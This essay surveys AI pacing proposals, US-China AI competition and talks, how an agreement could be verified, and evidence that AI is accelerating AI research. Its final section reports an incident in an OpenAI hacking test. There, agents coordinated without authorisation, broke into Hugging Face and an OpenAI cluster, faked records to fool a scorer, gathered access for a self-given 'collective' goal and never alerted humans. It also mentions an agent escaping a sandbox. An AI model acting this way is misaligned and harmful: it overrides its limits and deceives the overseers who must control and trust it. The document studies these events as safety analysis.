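1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Banks already work with supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed to this step whatever the others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
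3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The first step makes the other two easier, because evaluators working inside the companies could expose the kind of secret acceleration that worried Fudenberg and Koh.

Altman backed the call almost at once. He said that slowing down would have downsides but would be worth it, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk and Hassabis also spoke in favour of slowing down. Altman also announced that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that something is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). Older frameworks had concentrated on finished models, although a model can also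 do damage during training.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law complicates the second step. It forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for something worse. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver or new legislation before it began.

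Within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by executives don't necessarily mean there was one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the kind of conversation that could turn a race into a coordination game.

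A law that applied to every company would remove most of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another. A formal exemption from antitrust law looks less likely. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what is already legal.

### What the companies have done since

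Anthropic took its first step in October, when it started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

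In this case, competition demonstrably reduced how much the public can check, which matters for safety. The redactions were also made partly for safety reasons, since publishing a shortcut could speed up every developer. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted, so readers at least know that the evidence exists and that outsiders have seen it.

OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI system away from the outside world. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it did this "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI did not quantify it.

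On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had enough safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that all the developers have to follow the same rules so that careful companies don't get left behind, which is the collective action problem Anthropic cited in February.

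OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. The measure is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text, but it may miss what makes a model dangerous, because developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. The proposal also did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and getting every developer to agree on one of them will be hard.

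In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and pacing more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen this wait. Anthropic would meanwhile try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

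Anthropic had also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

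There is less evidence of restraint at Google and SpaceXAI. When Anthropic disclosed its training pauses at the start of September, Nolan described it as only the second leading company to do so, after OpenAI. Google's run of four releases came after Hassabis spoke in favour of slowing down. The releases don't look much like a slowdown, though they don't prove that he was insincere, because a company can release finished models quickly while it develops new ones slowly.

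### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable as a description of the company's position, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But the delay seems to postpone dangerous AI by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put it into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and got a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The company's research continues during the delay, so most of the progress happens anyway.

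*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table shows these estimates alongside Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
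|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays grow because the wait applies to each new generation of models, but they stay modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait adds about four months, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The agreement between the two sets of estimates isn't very reassuring, since both come from versions of the same model and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the wait would cover every small improvement, whereas under Anthropic's voluntary version the company decides which models advance the frontier.

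These estimates measure only the delay. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit won't show up in a forecast of when dangerous AI arrives.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is probably the closest thing we have to a measurement of how competition affects caution. The same chief executive thinks the longer wait is right when the law imposes it on everyone, but adopts one about 80 per cent shorter when only his own company has to observe it. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because he describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. But the gap is what the theory predicts, and it didn't require any rival to do anything unsafe.

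### Who gains from pacing

One objection to pacing is that it protects the companies already ahead. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei himself lends the objection some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". When he announced the 14-day wait and the delayed training, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This suggests that investors didn't expect heavy losses from either, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

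Whether the objection is right depends on the rule. Mandatory audits and evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. A waiting period that covers only frontier models puts the leaders at a disadvantage, because they have to wait while others catch up. A shared limit on capability would also let others catch up. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that companies should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably oppose both.

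*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of the open letter, attributes the companies' hurry to both competition and the need to pay off debts and justify high valuations. Ending the race wouldn't remove the financial pressure, because a monopolist with the same debts would also be in a hurry.

Other critics think the voluntary measures are much too weak. Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research wouldn't stop.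 The wait also applies only to Anthropic, so if OpenAI or Google reached the next stage first, Anthropic's restraint would have affected which company got there more than the date.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and he would rather have the companies pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

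The two men agree that companies shouldn't be the final judges of their own safety. Lifland expects bitter arguments whenever a government blocks a model, because the science of measuring risk is immature, but he prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own products. For now, companies mostly make that judgment themselves. At the end of September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

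## Whether the United States and China are racing, and the case for doing so

American AI companies that don't want to slow down can point to competition from one another and from China. The last step in Amodei's pacing plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Whether such an agreement is possible depends largely on what the American and Chinese governments are trying to achieve.

### American policy

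The US government describes its AI policy as a race. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" in the title, and *Against racing to AGI* quotes a line from it calling victory "imperative". The plan recommends removing rules that slow AI development, building data centres and power plants faster, and exporting American AI to allies. It also supports research on controlling AI systems and government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, but it sets no conditions under which a company would have to slow down.

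President Trump took the same line when company employees called for a slowdown in September 2026. He told journalists that he had no concerns about extinction but worried that America would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). Two weeks later, after the heads of the leading companies had also spoken in favour of slowing down, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "globalist regulation" of it in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

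The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said Xi Jinping had agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Chinese official statements still use "artificial intelligence". An American document about "super intelligence" is therefore usually about ordinary AI and isn't evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence in the sense used here.

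The US government has also tried to slow China down. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips best suited to AI, though not consistently. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed sales again that summer, and in December it agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 is still the best chip China is allowed to buy and that Chinese companies have ordered very few.

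Chinese companies have also rented advanced American chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also need extra licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which chips are especially likely to reach forbidden buyers.

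Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing if its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to build AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids slowing its own progress and tries to slow its competitors. American policy fits that description fairly well, but a government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, yet private companies still build the leading American models.

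### What China seems to want

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The government's 2017 plan was to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for AGI or superintelligence.

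China's spending on AI is large, but smaller than America's. In early 2025 China launched a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and the technology company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, or roughly $800 billion. The two Chinese figures are only part of China's total, but they would have to be a very small part for the two countries to be spending the same amount.

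Xi's speeches fit the view that China mainly wants to use AI widely in industry. In Shenzhen in November, he urged other governments to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The AI Futures Project's scenario had predicted that China would merge its companies' AI projects, but by mid-2026 the group had found no sign of this. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which the government would probably stop if it expected a secret lead to decide the future. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as using open-source AI to court the rest of the world.

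Other evidence suggests that China is racing. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Companies that are behind also have a commercial reason to give models away, since doing so can win users from the leaders. In October 2025 the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

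Mostly the same chips can be used to run factories and to train a superintelligence, so China's chip purchases don't show which it is pursuing. For now, the Chinese government appears more focused on industrial uses, though some Chinese companies clearly want AGI. The government could change course quickly if it came to believe what many people in Washington and San Francisco already believe about the rewards of winning. American officials who talk about winning may help persuade it.

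China has responded more warmly than the United States to calls for a slowdown, but it hasn't agreed to one. At the White House in September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He repeated the point in November and called for more coordination on safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He didn't accept any limit on speed either time. A country that is behind might well suspect that a slowdown would keep it behind, and China already complains that the chip controls hold its companies back.

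### How big is the gap?

In September, Trump said the American lead over China was about a year. It was about seven months in mid-2026 on the index the AI Futures Project used. Such indexes compare publicly available models, so they miss any that the leading American companies have not released to the public. Chinese developers may also tune their models to do well on the tests. Both problems would make the indexes understate the American lead.

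The gap in computing power is wider. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI systems they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Those systems made up only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and China has good reason to hide some of its own.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year for more than a decade. At that rate, a fivefold advantage in computing power would put a country only about a year ahead. The country behind could narrow the gap by learning from the leader's mistakes or by copying its models, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing.

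### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" was therefore at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject his conclusion, identify four assumptions behind it:

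- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the whole world.
- Its rivals' security and prosperity depend on which country that is.
- Some other country is racing, or soon will be.

If all four claims are true, a democracy that stops racing may hand permanent control of the world to a dictatorship. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still find this argument persuasive. Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first.

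Bessent made a more modest version of the argument in November, when he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. His argument is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or world domination. But it only supports keeping better defences than the attackers have, and a company could do that while testing its models thoroughly.

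Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes caution possible, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on alignment at the most dangerous moment and still finish first.

But a national lead may not give any one company time to slow down. If the United States is seven months ahead of China and its leading companies are one or two months apart, a company that pauses for three months loses its place to another American company, not to a Chinese one. Only the government could use the seven months, by making every American company slow down together. The argument therefore supports regulation at home much better than it supports the freedom from regulation that Trump prefers. He has called a year's lead "a lot" but has not proposed using any of it to slow down.

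Delaying AGI could also lead to deaths, because AGI might cure diseases and make everyone much richer. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07 per cent of everyone alive. Measured in lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AGI could prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. A delay could plausibly reduce the risk by that much if the risk is 10 per cent, but not if it is one in a million, because the reduction can't be larger than the risk itself. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would lower the threshold, and the extra decades of life that a cure for ageing might bring, which would raise it.

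Defenders of racing can reply that a delay would hardly reduce the danger, because researchers learn to align powerful models mainly by studying them, and may need the models' help. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but in 2024 it disbanded the team responsible. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the company hadn't given the team the 20 per cent of its computing power that it had promised. Better alignment research may well require better models, but companies also have to use the models for that research.

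The last argument is that restraint by one country changes nothing. Martin, a former Treasury official, describes "a collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that any technology that can be invented will be. That may be true over a century, but policy is usually concerned with the next few years. The argument is also hard to reconcile with complaints that China copies American models. If Chinese companies depend on copying, slower progress in America would slow them down too, although nobody knows by how much.

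### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting the four assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for the country most likely to win.

They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by a misaligned AGI, world domination by whoever controls an aligned AGI, a war to prevent such domination, the accumulating crises Kasirzadeh describes, and gradual disempowerment. These possibilities rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

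Suppose five catastrophes, including misaligned takeover, each have an independent 2 per cent chance of happening, and racing doubles each chance to 4 per cent. The chance of at least one happening rises from about 10 per cent to 18 per cent. For someone who thinks misaligned takeover is impossible, it still rises from about 8 per cent to 15 per cent.

It is less clear that racing would double all five risks. It plainly makes a preventive war more likely, but gradual disempowerment depends mostly on the users of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on earlier work for the premise that racing reduces safety, and that work includes a model by Armstrong and colleagues that assumes the premise.

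They then question whether being first would let a country dominate the others. The winner would have to turn better AI into factories and weapons before its rivals caught up, and they might still have nuclear missiles. If the winner couldn't dominate, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers could recover. This would also remove one of the five dangers, since nobody could use AGI to rule the world. The danger of war would remain, because it depends on what a frightened government believes about AGI, whether or not the belief is true.

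Their third objection is that racing makes the rival race. They set out the view they are attacking as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for the United States (only the order of the numbers matters to them):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **The US races** | 4 | 2 |

If China's choice is fixed, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. But China can watch what the United States does before deciding. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China will race if the United States does. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 to the United States. Holding back is worth 3 × p, where p is the chance that China would hold back in return, so it is better if p is above 73 per cent.

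That condition is hard to meet, and nobody has shown that China meets it. It is easier to meet if racing is dangerous for everyone. If each country loses 1 point whenever either races, the required chance falls to 55 per cent. An agreement that both countries could verify would also help, because the United States wouldn't have to rely on China's goodwill.

The arguments for racing and for restraint therefore both depend on a guess about China. The case for racing assumes that China will go ahead whatever America does, but the evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence at all is weak. The case for restraint assumes that China would respond in kind, and Xi's general statements about human control are only weak evidence that it would. America could learn more by talking to China, and would lose little by doing so.

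### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and didn't meet again for that purpose while Joe Biden was president. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable, which is a reason to hold them even if the two sides don't trust each other.

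The talks began in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) had reported beforehand that the Americans wanted to discuss watching for cyberattacks directed by AI. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

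When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up this channel and to hold another AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

Little progress in the US-China AI talks was visible by late November. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November,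 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

The most ambitious commitment came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military actions. That goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account mentions only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control, so it isn't clear that China thinks it has promised anything so specific. The new chip rule had come out only days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

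These contacts could make an accidental war less likely. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems without being told to, a quick message might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But such messages wouldn't slow AI development in either country, and neither government has publicly offered to discuss limiting its pace.

Constantin reports that the European Union called for global rules on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Since August 2025, the EU's own AI Act has already required developers who sell the most capable models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, to assess and reduce serious risks such as loss of control. But the EU has much less influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research, and none over what the Chinese or American armed forces build.

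### What an agreement would have to check

The incident channel needs almost no verification, because each side only has to report what it chooses to. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could check much of this without inspecting the other's laboratories, since anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Release requirements wouldn't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

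A limit on the size of training runs would need much more, but large runs are hard to hide because they require so many chips and so much power. A run of 10²⁷ calculations is an invented but realistic example. An Nvidia H100, now a fairly old chip, can sustain about 400 trillion calculations a second in training, so finishing the run within 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s. They would use around 400 megawatts, enough for roughly 300,000 homes. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to finish the same run.

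Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1 per cent of a country's declared chips were breaking the rules, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

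Undeclared chips are the harder problem. Inspectors would need sales records going back years, and a way to monitor new chips from the factory onwards. The United States is already building some of these tools for a different purpose. Its November rule makes foreign data centres identify their users, and some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. China is unlikely to trust American-designed monitoring equipment. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip could be secretly tracked or switched off. The two countries would probably have to develop the equipment together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for some nuclear inspections, or ask a third country they both trusted to develop it. AI 2040 assumes in its imagined treaty that they could do this within a few years.

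Counting chips wouldn't be enough to enforce Amodei's proposed limit on using AI to improve AI. A data centre where thousands of AI models are doing research looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and neither the United States nor China would readily give the other's inspectors that kind of access.

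The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be even harder to verify. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether an officer has to approve a strike. Even if inspectors confirmed in peacetime that approval was required, either army could remove the requirement with a software update once a war began.

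## What AI systems have done: faster research and actions nobody authorised

Limits on AI research are worth the trouble only if the research is dangerous. The argument that a race ends in loss of control assumes that AI speeds up AI research and that the resulting systems act against their developers' wishes. Both assumptions became easier to test in 2026, when companies published measurements of their own research and accounts of what their systems had done without permission.

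### How much AI speeds up AI research

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

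AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The best model made it run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done at that point. In 64 per cent of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice. Five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent. But using only sessions where the researcher had chosen badly favoured the models. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only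 about 20 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach complete recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and calls for extreme caution (quoted in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*).

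The companies' figures measure activity more than progress, and the companies have an interest in looking advanced. The best independent estimate comes from the METR team inside Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When the team included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

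The team guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the same figure from METR's work, and it puts real events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Earlier in the year they had judged that events were behind the scenario. They now all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather give up its human researchers than give up AI.

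That is a big change to base largely on one estimate, especially since readers can't check most of the evidence. METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted Risk Report, thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's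 early-warning threshold.

### Why the speed-up may stall

AI can speed up research, but it can't directly give a company more chips to run experiments on. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its original time, so it goes about three times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only four times as fast.

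The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so later ones take more work. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that this makes the doubling more impressive. If overall progress has doubled despite scarce chips and harder problems, AI must have sped up the research itself by much more than a factor of two. The same reasoning suggests that the next doubling will need an even larger improvement.

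Sceptics such as Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that the process will run away. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. METR's evidence is about the past year, when companies were also buying far more computing power. OpenAI says its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but also that its supply of chips had grown a lot.

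Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, which makes human review a bottleneck. The company now has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A company in a hurry could remove the bottleneck by having humans review less. Competition could therefore weaken oversight as research speeds up, even if companies still ran all their safety tests.

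### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a set of tests in which AI agents had to break into software. To see what the models could do, it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. Tens of thousands of agents took part, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the three researchers work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

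Many of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, one agent gave up on solving its task properly, found a way to leave messages for the others, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had found by cheating, so instead of just submitting the answers, hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool it. Some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On 11 July they broke in, and around 700 agents joined the attack.

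OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its answer. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and they could have had full marks several days earlier.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

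### Misaligned or reckless?

Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that doing so was out of bounds. One justified carrying on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others objected to particular steps. When one agent asked the board for permission to email a real person for access to some data, another vetoed this as manipulative, but the hacking continued. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

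An agent that pushes to finish its task and ignores the damage is reckless, and much of this behaviour fits that description. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the "collective". They had taken on a goal that no human had given them, which is misalignment in the sense used here. This behaviour also looks a little like the influence-seeking Christiano described in 2019, although the agents still sought influence mostly as a means to a test score.

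The agents also faked entries in the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least one faked entry in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All the faked entries they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer, not people. Tricking a scorer is less sinister than hiding from their developers, but it would take the same skill.

These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have.

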